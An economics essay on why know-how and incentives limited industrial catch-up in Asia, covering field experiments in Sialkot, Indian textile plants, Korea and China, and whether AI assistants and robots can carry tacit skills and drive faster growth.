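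Clark concludes that something in the local environment, perhaps culture, held workers back. Visitors to Bombay saw spinners who had little to do but refused to look after more spindles. Some told a visitor that taking on more would be unfair to the many people without work. Weavers had similar disputes, but over different numbers of looms in each country. Indian weavers resisted moving from one loom to two, French weavers from three to four, and British weavers from four to six. Clark therefore doubts that the strength of unions or bargaining in particular factories can explain the pattern.

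This explanation is weaker than his case against the alternatives. He reached it by elimination, and "culture" can be a label for what we don't understand, just as "tacit know-how" and "unmeasured barriers" can. It also doesn't easily explain Japan, where output per worker rose sharply between the wars while Bombay's changed much less. Cultures can change in a generation, but new ways of recruiting, training and paying workers seem a more likely cause of Japan's rise.

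The economist Gavin Wright suggested to Clark that workers might learn shortcuts from experienced colleagues, so that skill belonged to the workforce as a whole. Clark replied that British managers, many of whom had started as workers, should have been able to teach these methods, but this assumes they could put the methods into words. Mills in the American South could also learn from experienced mills elsewhere in the country, which may be why their new workers did so well.

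Wilkins (1987), in *Efficiency and Management*, discussed the role of managers. In Bombay, foremen known as jobbers did much of the hiring and kept their own hold over the workers, so a British manager might know how a Lancashire mill ran but be unable to run his own that way.

The mills are therefore good evidence that machines and technical advice weren't enough, but they don't show clearly what was missing. The visitors disagreed about incentives. One reported that Bombay spinners would take on more spindles only at the full rate of pay, which sounds like a dispute over who would get the savings. Another said that no chance of higher earnings would persuade them. Nobody tested this by offering extra money to some workers and not others, as a team of economists did a century later in Pakistan.

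### A better die for cutting footballs

*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) studies football makers in Sialkot, a city that produces about 30 million balls a year. A standard ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die and a press. Pentagons, unlike hexagons, don't fit together without gaps, so cutting them wasted more than a fifth of each sheet. The economists designed a die that packed the pentagons more tightly, raising the number cut from each sheet from about 250 to at least 272.

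Switching to the new die saved about 1 per cent of the cost of a ball, in an industry where profit margins averaged 8 per cent. A typical firm could recover the cost of switching in 43 days, or 22 if it got the die free. In May 2012 the economists gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and showed their cutters how to use it. Fifteen months later, only five had made more than 1,000 balls with it.

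When the economists asked 18 of the firms why they weren't using the die, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling. More than 90 per cent of the firms in the city paid cutters by the piece. The new die slowed cutters down, at least at first, so they would earn less per hour while the owner kept the savings on material. The one firm that adopted the die without being given one paid its cutters a monthly salary with a bonus. It was among the city's largest firms and eventually bought 40 of the dies.

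Owners could easily have compensated their cutters, because even if the new die doubled the time it took to cut pentagons, paying for the extra time would have added only about 0.15 per cent to the cost of a ball. But many owners didn't know how much the die saved, because they relied on the cutters to tell them. One cutter privately told the economists' team that he got 10 to 12 extra pieces from a sheet, then told his employer that he got two to four.

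An owner who knows that cutters have this motive may still have good reason to listen to them. Atkin and colleagues' model includes three kinds of new die: one that is slower and saves nothing, one that is slower but saves material, and one that is faster. A cutter on piece rates will recommend only the faster die. An owner who follows his advice adopts the faster die and avoids the useless one, but misses the one that saves material. If material-saving dies are rare, following the advice may be reasonable.

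In September 2013 the economists tested the explanation on the 31 original firms that were still making balls. They reminded every firm about the die and offered another demonstration. In half of the firms, chosen at random, they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered one cutter and one printer a bonus of about a month's pay for showing the owner that they could use the die well.

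Each half included 13 firms that had not yet adopted the technology. Within six months, five of the 13 offered the bonus had started using the technology. None of the other 13 had, though one did later. If the offer had made no difference, all five adopters would have been in the bonus group by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. The sample is small, but a few hundred dollars had a surprisingly large effect on firms that typically sold $57,000 worth of balls a month.

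The owners lacked knowledge because their workers had an incentive to withhold it. The free die and the first demonstration had not solved this problem. The bonus gave the cutter a reason to cooperate and the owner a convincing demonstration. The economists argue that it did more than draw attention to the die, but the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the incentive from that of the demonstration. It would have helped to include a group of firms in which an outsider showed the owner the savings without paying the cutter.

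Atkin and colleagues think owners probably kept their old pay schemes because they saw too little benefit in changing them, rather than because no alternative had occurred to them. A special rate for one die might have led workers to demand special rates for others. Workers would also have had reason to hide faster methods if they feared that owners would cut the piece rate whenever output rose, so owners had reason to leave rates alone. These obstacles existed in ordinary private firms that sold nearly all their output in competitive markets abroad, so they could remain even after a country removed its tariffs and monopolies.

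### Free consultants in Indian textile plants

An experiment in Indian weaving points more towards missing knowledge. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month assessing each plant and four more months helping it introduce basic practices, such as recording defects, maintaining looms on schedule and tracking yarn stocks. A comparison group received only the assessment.

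The practices raised productivity by 17 per cent in the first year by improving quality and efficiency and reducing inventories. Within three years, the firms that received the full help had also opened more plants. None of this required new looms or a change in the law, and the owners already had a strong incentive to raise profits.

Bloom and colleagues conclude that the firms had not acted earlier mainly for lack of information. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that many owners had not heard of the practices or didn't realise how much they mattered. Factories elsewhere had used such methods for decades, so more than a few experts could have taught them. But an owner who has never recorded defects has little idea of what they cost him. Cohen and Levinthal describe a similar problem in firms that know too little about a field to see why they should learn it.

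Institutions still help to explain how so many badly run firms survived. In a competitive market, well-run firms should expand and take customers from them. But Indian owners were reluctant to hand control to managers from outside the family, partly because the courts offered little protection if a manager stole from them. A family with no spare sons or brothers might therefore stay small even if it knew how to run a larger business. Better courts would have let firms that already knew how to maintain their looms grow faster, though they would not have taught the other firms how to do it.

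When Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned nine years after the experiment, they found that the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but still used many more than the comparison plants did (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). They also report in the working paper that a significant gap in performance remained. The most common reasons for dropping practices included managers leaving and directors having too little time.

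Many practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firms, but few to other firms in the study. Owners could pass know-how between their own plants, but had no reason to teach their rivals. A rival could have hired consultants, but would first have had to believe the advice was worth paying for.

A gain of 17 per cent is large for five months of advice, but an economy growing by 7 per cent a year gains as much in a little over two years. A gain of that size can't account for the severalfold differences between rich and poor countries. Consultants can also introduce practices like these one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a plant could learn to make something it had never made.

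### Arrangements that help copying and later get in the way

The kinds of firm that governments favour may also suit copying better than inventing. *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2006) compares two ways of running an economy. One keeps established firms and managers in place and often shields them from competition, so they have the profits to invest on a large scale and adopt foreign technology. The other replaces weak managers and lets new firms in. This reduces investment somewhat but puts better people in charge, and their skill matters more when there is little left to copy.

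A simplified version of their equation for a country's technology is

next year's *A* = η × *F* + γ × *A*

where *A* is the country's technology this year and *F* is the frontier's. The first term represents copying and the second what the country does with its own technology. Protecting established firms raises η, while selecting better managers raises γ. Suppose, for illustration, that the frontier grows by 2 per cent a year, that η is 0.03 and γ is 0.98 under protection, and that they are 0.02 and 1.00 under selection.

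| Country's technology as a share of the frontier | Growth with protected firms | Growth with selection |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 8% |
| 50% | 4% | 4% |
| 75% | 2% | 2.7% |

In this example, a country grows faster with protected firms until it reaches half the frontier's level. If it keeps protecting them, it stops catching up at 75 per cent of the frontier's level, while a country that ends the protection continues to catch up. But the protected firms have grown rich by then and can pay politicians to keep the protection. In Parente and Prescott's account, barriers mostly hold a country back, whereas here a barrier can speed up growth at first and slow it later.

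Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti report that as countries approached the frontier, growth slowed more in those with high barriers to new firms than in those with low barriers. This fits the model, but countries with high barriers also differ in other ways that could explain the pattern. The model also doesn't justify all protection of favoured firms, since the early benefit depends on those firms investing in better technology, and many just raise their prices instead.

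### South Korea's subsidies and China's research spending

South Korea subsidised heavy industry during the 1970s, when its firms were buying large amounts of foreign technology. The contracts often included blueprints and training by foreign engineers. Firms had to report these contracts to the government, which left an unusually good record. Jaedo Choi and Younghun Shim used the records in *Technology Adoption and Late Industrialization* to compare firms that obtained foreign technology with similar firms whose agreed contracts fell through for reasons on the seller's side.

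The firms that got the technology became more productive, and so did other firms nearby. The gains to nearby firms are a reason for the subsidy, because a firm deciding whether to buy a technology doesn't count them and may not buy even when the country as a whole would gain. In Choi and Shim's model, a temporary subsidy could have a permanent effect, because each firm that adopted made adoption more worthwhile for the next.

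South Korea needed both know-how and incentives. The subsidies would have achieved little without foreign engineers to teach Korean staff, and fewer firms would have paid for those engineers without the subsidies. The comparison of contracts is fairly strong evidence that the technology raised productivity. The claim that South Korea would have industrialised much less without the policy depends on the model, since nobody can observe that outcome.

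In *From Adoption to Innovation*, Choi and Shim find that after firms adopted foreign technology, productivity grew faster in those that were further behind the seller, even though they paid lower fees. South Korea later shifted its support from buying foreign technology towards domestic research, and in their model such a switch becomes the better policy as the gap closes. Acemoglu and his colleagues feared that protected firms would prevent this change. South Korea made it even though its large business groups were powerful, so political resistance to a switch is not inevitable.

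China has made the same move on a much larger scale, but much of the money seems to have gone to the wrong firms. Michael König, Kjetil Storesletten, Zheng Song and Fabrizio Zilibotti study where it went in *From Imitation to Innovation* (2022). In their model, a firm can improve by copying a more productive firm or by doing its own research. Firms far behind have plenty to copy, so research usually makes more sense for the leaders. Subsidies and political favours can lead weaker firms to do research instead of copying, so an extra yuan of research adds less to growth than it should.

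The economists fitted the model to data on Chinese firms from 2007 to 2012 and checked it against Taiwan. They conclude that misallocated research spending had a large effect on Chinese TFP growth. The estimated size of that effect depends on how well the model separates bad policy from ordinary differences between firms, such as a firm having better projects than its productivity suggests.

China offered a lower corporate tax rate to firms whose research spending passed a set share of sales, and many firms reported spending just above the threshold. In a 2021 study, Zhao Chen and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the reported research spending was other costs relabelled as research. They also estimate that doubling genuine research would raise a firm's productivity by 9 per cent, so the scheme had some benefit. But national research spending is a poor measure of how much a country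 is learning if firms can gain by relabelling their costs.

### Changing one thing at a time

The best way to tell the two explanations apart is to find places where know-how arrived but institutions stayed the same, and places where only institutions changed.

The Indian weaving plants and the Chinese steel plants are two of the cleaner examples of know-how changing while institutions stayed the same. In China, plants with and without Soviet training operated under the same planners and pay rules. Output rose in both cases, so know-how can help even where institutions are poor. Bangladesh's clothing industry is a larger but less clean example. In 1979 the Bangladeshi company Desh sent about 130 employees to South Korea to train with Daewoo, and most of them later left to join or start other clothing firms. The industry grew enormously despite the country's weak courts and widespread corruption.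 But the government also let exporters import cloth duty-free and made these imports easier to finance, so a narrow set of rules changed along with the know-how.

Iron ore mines around the Great Lakes, in the United States and Canada, faced little foreign competition until cheap Brazilian ore threatened them in the early 1980s. Their output per worker had hardly changed for a decade, then doubled within a few years. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2005), James Schmitz attributes most of the gain to changes in work rules, such as letting machine operators do repairs that had been reserved for specialists. Managers and workers already knew how to produce more, but they accepted the changes only when their mines were at risk of closing.

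After 1978, Chinese families took over land that teams had farmed collectively, and could keep or sell what they grew beyond a quota. In *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (1992), Justin Yifu Lin attributes about half of the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984 to this change, and some of the rest to better prices and greater use of fertiliser. Growth slowed once nearly every village had switched to family farming.

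Better incentives seem to have produced quick gains from skills people already had. Soviet training also had some quick effects, but its benefits kept growing for forty years as the plants adopted new processes. These few cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest following reforms for longer than the year or two that most experiments last.

A more decisive test would divide similar plants into four groups. One would receive training, another would change how it shared savings with workers, a third would do both, and the fourth would do neither. If training alone achieved nearly as much as the combination, lack of know-how would be the main obstacle, and cheaper teaching could help a great deal without wider reform. If training worked only where workers also gained, even an excellent teacher would have little effect in a firm like those in Sialkot until the owner changed how workers were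 paid. The test would also need to include some plants learning to make an unfamiliar product, because workers who already know their trade have much less to learn than people starting an industry from nothing.

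## Whether AI systems can carry know-how

Soviet experts had trained staff at only 98 of China's 304 new steel plants before the Soviet Union called them home. An AI system with their knowledge could have taught at all 304 at once, but only if software can learn this kind of know-how and pass it on.

An AI system could bring know-how to a new place by advising the people who work there, doing mental work itself, or controlling machines. Advising requires the least from the AI because people can fill in what it leaves out, but they have to know which advice to follow. An AI system that works alone has to judge whether its own results are good enough. A robot must also handle objects and surroundings that differ from those it was trained on.

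### Advice for customer-support staff

The best evidence on advice comes from a large American software company. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied its technical support staff, who answered customers in online chats and mostly worked in the Philippines. The company gave them an assistant based on one of OpenAI's GPT language models. Its developer had trained it further on past chats, labelled by how long each took, whether it solved the problem, and whether the worker was a top performer. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and relevant documents, and staff could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

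The company introduced the assistant gradually, mainly because only two people ran the introductory sessions and the budget covered a limited number of licences. Some workers therefore had it months before colleagues in the same team. The economists compared changes in the two groups' output, using data on 5,172 workers. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. The least skilled fifth of workers gained 36 per cent, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing and the quality of their work fell slightly. New staff with the assistant did as well after two months as staff without it after more than six.

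Managers decided who got the assistant first, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomized one. But workers the company had picked at random for a small earlier pilot gained about as much.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked for signs that the assistant had spread the habits of the best workers. When the assistant stopped working, staff who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This was true of workers who had often followed its suggestions from the start, but not of those who had usually ignored them, so some workers had learned from the assistant as well as relying on it. The economists also compared the wording of high-skilled and low-skilled workers' chats, on a scale where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning. The similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61 with the assistant. They call this evidence only suggestive, because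 what workers write also depends on what customers ask.

Many of these habits are hard to write down as rules. The best workers, for example, tended to ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that software can pick up tacit know-how from examples and pass it on. But the know-how passed only between workers who did the same job for the same company. The company also had a record of every chat and its result, and few factories have comparable records of shop-floor work.

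Even in customer service, the gains may not carry over to other companies. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI improved staff's conversations with customers but not their success in solving customers' problems. It also disrupted the work of the best staff.

### Advice for people who have to judge it

General business advice, by contrast, had no clear average effect on revenue or profit in a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group an assistant based on GPT-4. According to *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version of the study, entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15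 per cent.

The weaker workers at the software company gained the most from AI help, but the weaker entrepreneurs in Kenya did worse with it. Stronger and weaker entrepreneurs seemed to ask similar questions and get similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on. A support worker finds out within minutes whether a reply has helped, and the assistant had already learned from the results of many similar chats. A shopkeeper who gets five sensible-sounding suggestions has to know which one suits the shop, and may not find out for months whether the choice was right. As Cohen and Levinthal would expect, the people who already knew more could make better use of outside knowledge.

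The Kenyan assistant also had to rely on what the owners told it, whereas the consultants in the Indian textile experiment spent a month studying each plant before they helped change anything. The Kenyan result therefore shows the limits of general advice. An AI system that could inspect a business's stock and accounts might do better.

In physical work, a learner may understand an instruction and still be unable to carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Neither group had a human teacher. After eight weeks, 5.2 per cent of those with AI had completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it.

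This difference is between four people out of 77 with AI and five out of 76 without it, so it is weak evidence about whether AI helped. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of people would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. When they later combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through tasks they didn't finish.

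AI helped much more clearly with questions that people could answer at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), it raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The two results may differ partly because people learn some skills better by watching than by reading. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

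But one task that specialists had expected to require personal teaching was easier than they thought. Without AI, 55 per cent of people completed it, and with AI 69 per cent did, a difference just short of statistical significance. Experts may therefore overestimate how much of their know-how beginners can learn only from a teacher.

Hong and colleagues' trial used AI models that are now more than a year old, so it's a poor guide to what current ones can do. It also had no group with a human teacher, so we don't know whether an experienced instructor would have raised the success rate to 10 per cent or to 90, and therefore how far the AI fell short of the expert it might replace.

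### Mental work without human help

If an AI system does the work itself, nobody has to understand its advice, but the system also has to make the difficult choices. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks on their own. They took the research questions from two AI papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to rented computers for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

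The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and fixed faults in the rented computers, though the researchers had to repair one bug in the agents' software. Most of the study's co-authors who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

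Both agents started with ideas similar to the authors'. They then dropped the most ambitious ones after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

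An experienced researcher who gets a negative result has a sense of whether the idea was wrong or the test was too weak. People often learn this judgement by working with a supervisor and seeing which failures deserve another try. Published papers seldom describe abandoned attempts, so an AI system that learned mainly from papers would have seen few of them. This is only one possible explanation, and the study's co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked judgement, lacked creativity, or got stuck on their first conclusions.

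Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had produced the work, and may have preferred their own approaches. In a repeat of one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced work with similar faults, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

These tests asked the agents to discover something new, whereas a country that is catching up mostly needs to make known designs work, so the agents' engineering matters more here than the rejected papers. They could deal with unfamiliar faults for days without help, which is encouraging, but a failed fix costs much less in software than in a blast furnace.

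### Robots that learn from people

A robot can learn a job from a person who guides it through the movements, or from recordings of people doing the job. A model learns from these demonstrations which movement should come next, given what the robot's cameras show. Engineers don't have to describe the skill in words, so this method could in principle pass on the kind of know-how Polanyi had in mind.

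BMW and the Swiss company mimic robotics tried both kinds of demonstration on car parts. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) describes a model that predicts how the scene in front of the robot will change and uses that prediction to choose the robot's movements. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026), the project used nearly 77 hours of footage from cameras worn by people handling parts. After two more hours of guided demonstrations, the robot completed the final stage of a task in 31 of 40 trials. It had to place soft foam covers in a narrow row, the right way round. Two hours is very little training, but a robot that fails almost a quarter of the time would still need someone to watch it.

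Success depends heavily on how closely the training matches the test. The table gives examples from *HumDex* (2026), *Dexterous Point Policy* (2026), *RoboDream* (2026) and *OpenRUA* (2026). The tasks differ, so only the two figures within each row are comparable.

| Study | What differed | Success when training matched the test | Success when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dexterous Point Policy* | Objects | 82% | 77% |
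| *HumDex*, robot data only | Position, object or background | 97% | 30–40% |
| *RoboDream* | Place | 36% | 0% |
| *OpenRUA*, a model trained on demonstrations | Task | 42% | 0.2% |

A person who can pick up a bread roll can do it on a different tablecloth, but the robot in *HumDex* usually couldn't. Adding recordings of people to its training nearly doubled its success in new conditions, but those recordings included the new objects and tablecloths, so the model had already seen them. The robot did well when the model learned first from people and then from robot data, but it never succeeded when the model learned from both at once, probably because people and robots move differently.

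Software can also adapt old recordings to a new place. In *RoboDream*, it redrew demonstrations from elsewhere to look as if they took place at the robot's own site. The robot succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time when its training mix included these adapted recordings, compared with 45 per cent when the mix included the originals. Varied demonstrations also help. The robot in *HuMI* (2026) learned to squat and pick up a bottle from 350 human demonstrations in seven places, then succeeded in 14 of 20 trials in new places with new objects.

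How much a robot learns from a recording also depends on the method. Two earlier methods, trained on the same human demonstrations as *Dexterous Point Policy*, succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. The recordings may therefore already contain some of the know-how that robots now fail to pick up.

The closest equivalent to watching a visiting expert is showing a robot how a person does a task it has never been trained on. In *RoboDemo* (2026), a robot system that saw such demonstrations succeeded in 11.5 per cent of trials across five tasks, compared with 22 per cent for the best rival method. The system's results varied widely between tasks, and it succeeded in 47.5 per cent of trials at folding a box.

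General AI models can already control robots to some extent without learning from demonstrations. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without help from any model trained to move robots. Astra succeeded in 22 per cent of trials on average, about 3 percentage points more than the best publicly available robot model. On one task it succeeded in 60 per cent of trials, while every public model succeeded in less than 1 per cent. On another task it failed every trial, while the best public model succeeded in 90 per cent. It was weaker than the best public model on tasks that were long or needed precision, as many factory jobs do.

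These results show that robots can learn some skills from people and use them in places they haven't seen, but mostly for short tasks such as moving objects around. They fail more often than any factory would accept from a trained worker.

### What the recordings leave out

Language models could learn from the enormous amount of text on the internet, but no comparable source of data exists for physical work. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of to get more data* reports that the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks contains only 3,500 hours.

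Companies are now paying people to record more video of household chores. Yang (2026), in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, describes Micro1, a company that collects more than 160,000 hours of household video a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries. One of its executives said that robots would probably need billions of hours. At its current rate, Micro1 would take more than 500 years to collect one billion. The company sells this data, so it has a reason to say robots need a lot of it, but more recordings do seem to help. *EgoScale* (2026) found that robots got steadily better at using their hands as researchers trained them on more video of people.

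Video also leaves out much of the information a skilled worker uses, such as how hard a hand is pressing or how hot a surface feels. And it rarely shows whether the work turned out well. The customer-support assistant could learn from good and bad chats because someone had labelled the results. A video of a furnace operator is much less useful if nobody can connect it to the batch of steel that cracked three weeks later.

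The sensors and gloves that Noah Smith suggests for rare-earth refiners could supply some of this, especially if they also measured pressure and temperature. A factory could link each recording to later quality tests. As *ActiveScale* (2026) points out, a head-mounted camera also records how an expert moves to get a better view, which is a clue to what they think is worth checking. But a plant most needs an expert during serious breakdowns, and a month of normal work contains few of them. Companies would have to record many plants for a long time, or ask experienced workers to explain how they would handle a breakdown.

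Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* that so much knowledge is local and tied to a particular situation that capturing it would take cameras and microphones almost everywhere. That may be true of a whole economy, but a steelmaker needs to record only the jobs in its own mills. Their argument is more persuasive for knowledge about local customers and suppliers, which a recording from another country wouldn't contain.

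Workers may also not want to share what they know. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) reports that factory workers in India are being asked to wear cameras so that robots can eventually take over their work. Like the football cutters in Sialkot, these workers might keep their best methods to themselves. Even cooperative workers may stop producing good examples once they have AI. The best customer-support staff followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, although this made their work slightly worse. Later versions of the assistant might therefore have fewer good examples to learn from.

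Practice can replace some recordings. In *SUGAR* (2026), a humanoid robot's model learned from human video and practised in simulation. The real robot then succeeded in six to nine of ten trials on each of six tasks. But simulated training has to resemble the place where the robot works. The robots in *KnowDemo* (2026), which learned from simulated demonstrations, succeeded in 50 to 70 per cent of trials but often failed when a microwave or cabinet was in an unexpected position.

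Robots could also learn from real work, but a company will use them only if they are already fairly useful. Deepak Pathak, the head of the robotics company Skild, described this to Understanding AI as a chicken-and-egg problem. Companies could start robots on easy jobs where mistakes do little harm, then move them to harder ones. This might solve the problem, but it would take time, as training human apprentices does.

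### Comparing an AI teacher with a human one

To find out whether AI can do what a visiting expert does, researchers would have to compare the two directly in places where nobody has made the product before. They could choose 90 small workshops in a country with no experience of, say, casting precision metal parts, and give them all the same machines, manuals and pay rules. A third would get nothing more, a third would get an AI adviser trained on recordings from experienced plants abroad, and a third would get experienced human trainers for six months.

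The researchers would then track how much each workshop produced and scrapped. If the workshops with AI did about as well as those with trainers, AI could relieve the shortage of teachers. If they did no better than those with only manuals, the important know-how would still be in people's heads.

After two years, the researchers could change the metal that the workshops use, so that some of the old settings no longer worked. This would test whether AI had taught the workshops to adapt, as Soviet training did for the Chinese steel plants. Half of the workshops with AI would lose it, and half would keep it, since AI can remain in place after visiting advisers would have left. If only the workshops that kept AI coped, the AI would have carried the know-how without teaching it to the workers. That might be enough for production, but it would leave the workshops dependent on whoever supplied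 the AI.

A similar test for robots would be to count the hours of local demonstrations each new factory needs before its robots work as reliably as those in the first. If the tenth factory needed far fewer hours than the second, the robots would be carrying know-how between factories. If it needed just as many, the robots would be learning almost from scratch in each factory.

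## Whether the speed of past catch-up is a ceiling for AI-driven growth

Anyone who doubts the forecasts of explosive growth can turn the record of China, Japan and South Korea into an argument:

1. The fastest followers could copy a century's worth of existing technology, so they did not have to wait for inventions.
2. They still didn't grow by much more than 10 per cent a year for long, so something other than a shortage of ideas held them back.
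3. The same thing would hold back an economy run by AI, which would also have to invent whatever it could not copy.
4. AI is therefore unlikely to make a large economy grow much faster than 10 per cent a year for long.

The first two steps fit the historical record well. The third depends on whether follower countries mainly lacked workers, which AI could supply, or needed years to get new plants running properly.

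### Diminishing returns with a fixed workforce

Suppose a country invests half of its output, and each dollar of its machines and buildings produces 50 cents of output a year. About 7 per cent of its capital wears out annually. The capital stock grows by 18 per cent in the first year (0.5 × 0.5 − 0.07). If the workforce and technology stay the same and capital's share of income is a third, output grows only a third as fast, by 6 per cent.

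Growth then slows, because the same workers have to run more machines. When capital has doubled, each dollar of it produces about 31 cents, and output grows by 3 per cent a year. Growth stops when output is 89 per cent above its starting level, because replacing worn-out equipment then uses up all the investment.

Actual catch-up economies postponed this slowdown by raising productivity and employing more people. But even in Singapore, where the employed share of the population nearly doubled in 24 years, that increase added less than 3 per cent a year to the workforce. No country's workforce has grown by anything close to 18 per cent a year, so history doesn't show how fast an economy could grow if labour grew as fast as capital.

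Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, applies similar reasoning to the last 10,000 years. For most of that time, higher output led to a larger population, which produced still more, and growth accelerated. In the late nineteenth century, higher output stopped leading to a larger population, and growth in the leading economies settled at a steady rate. On this view, AI would restore the link between output and the number of workers, because a richer economy could build more AI workers.

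A shortage of workers doesn't fully explain the speed of catch-up growth, though. China's TFP grew by only about 3 per cent a year, even though the country had a huge number of better methods left to adopt. TFP already accounts for the number of workers, so something else must have held it back. An AI economy might also be slow to improve its methods, but it could still grow by building more plants like the ones it already had.

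### Growth when machines supply the labour

Under full automation, machines can do all the mental and physical work that production needs. Robots and computers are capital, so investment adds to the labor supply as well as to equipment. Doubling the capital stock therefore doubles output, without diminishing returns.

Let *s* be the share of output that the economy reinvests, *q* the yearly output from each unit of capital, and *d* the share of capital that wears out each year. With capital *K*, output is *qK*. The economy adds *sqK* of new capital a year and loses *dK*. Dividing the difference by *K* gives the growth rate of both capital and output:

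*g* = *sq* − *d*

With the same illustrative values (*s* = 0.5, *q* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.07), output grows by 18 per cent a year instead of 6, without slowing down, and doubles about every four years.

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) also uses 18 per cent, a figure from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh that combines the same *q* with investment of 56 per cent and depreciation of 10 per cent. Latham-Proença warns that this isn't an empirical estimate, and says he has no credible figure for *q* in an economy of robots, data centres, mines and power systems that reproduce one another. If such an economy invested only a quarter of its output, and 5 per cent of its capital wore out each year, *q* would have to be 0.92 to give the same growth.

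He also estimates growth under partial automation, using a curve that runs from 2 per cent today to 18 per cent under full automation. On this curve, growth would reach 7.7 per cent if machines took over half of the tasks people do now, and 12.1 per cent if they took over three quarters. The shape of the curve is an assumption, but it illustrates how an economy could automate much of its work and still grow no faster than China did.

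Missing know-how lowers *q* in the equation. If copied plants are only 60 per cent as efficient as the original, *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and growth falls from 18 to 8 per cent. Growth falls by more than half because the machines still wear out just as fast.

The Chinese steel plants give some idea of how large the loss might be. Two years after Soviet training, plants with only the machines produced about 7 per cent less than plants that also had the training. A loss of that size would reduce growth in the example to 16 per cent. After forty years they produced a third less, which would reduce growth to about 10 per cent. The smaller loss is probably the better guide, because much of the later gap came from newer processes that an economy copying its existing plants wouldn't need.

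The loss could also be much larger if inexperienced plants waste materials. Suppose a plant turns $50 of materials into $100 of goods, and a poor copy turns the same materials into only $60. The value added falls from $50 to $10, so *q* falls by 80 per cent, and the economy in the example would shrink. Wasted labour would do less damage. The overstaffed Chinese cotton mills of 1910 seem to have produced about as much per machine as British ones, and if robot workers were cheap, using extra ones would add relatively little to costs.

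### Binder's calculation

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) replaces the single *q* with data on 402 American industries. Binder uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, and he argues that it could also control robots. He assumes no other new technology and asks how fast the economy could grow by building more of what it already has.

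His data come from input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. Making aluminium, for example, takes certain amounts of ore, electricity and machining. Other tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry uses. If nobody consumes anything, the output of every industry has to satisfy

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* lists the industries' outputs. The term *Ax* is what they use up as materials, *Dx* is what they need to replace worn-out capital, and *gBx* is the new capital they need to grow at the rate *g*. Binder uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that makes *g* as large as possible. With only one industry, the equation reduces to *g* = *q* − *d*, which is the earlier formula with everything reinvested.

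He finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. The table gives more detailed results from Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a longer series that uses 398 industries. Each row adds an assumption to the ones above it.

| Assumption | Years to double, plants run as now | Years to double, plants run round the clock |
|---|---|---|
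| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Firms pay for robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| New equipment takes a month to come into use, and buildings six months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

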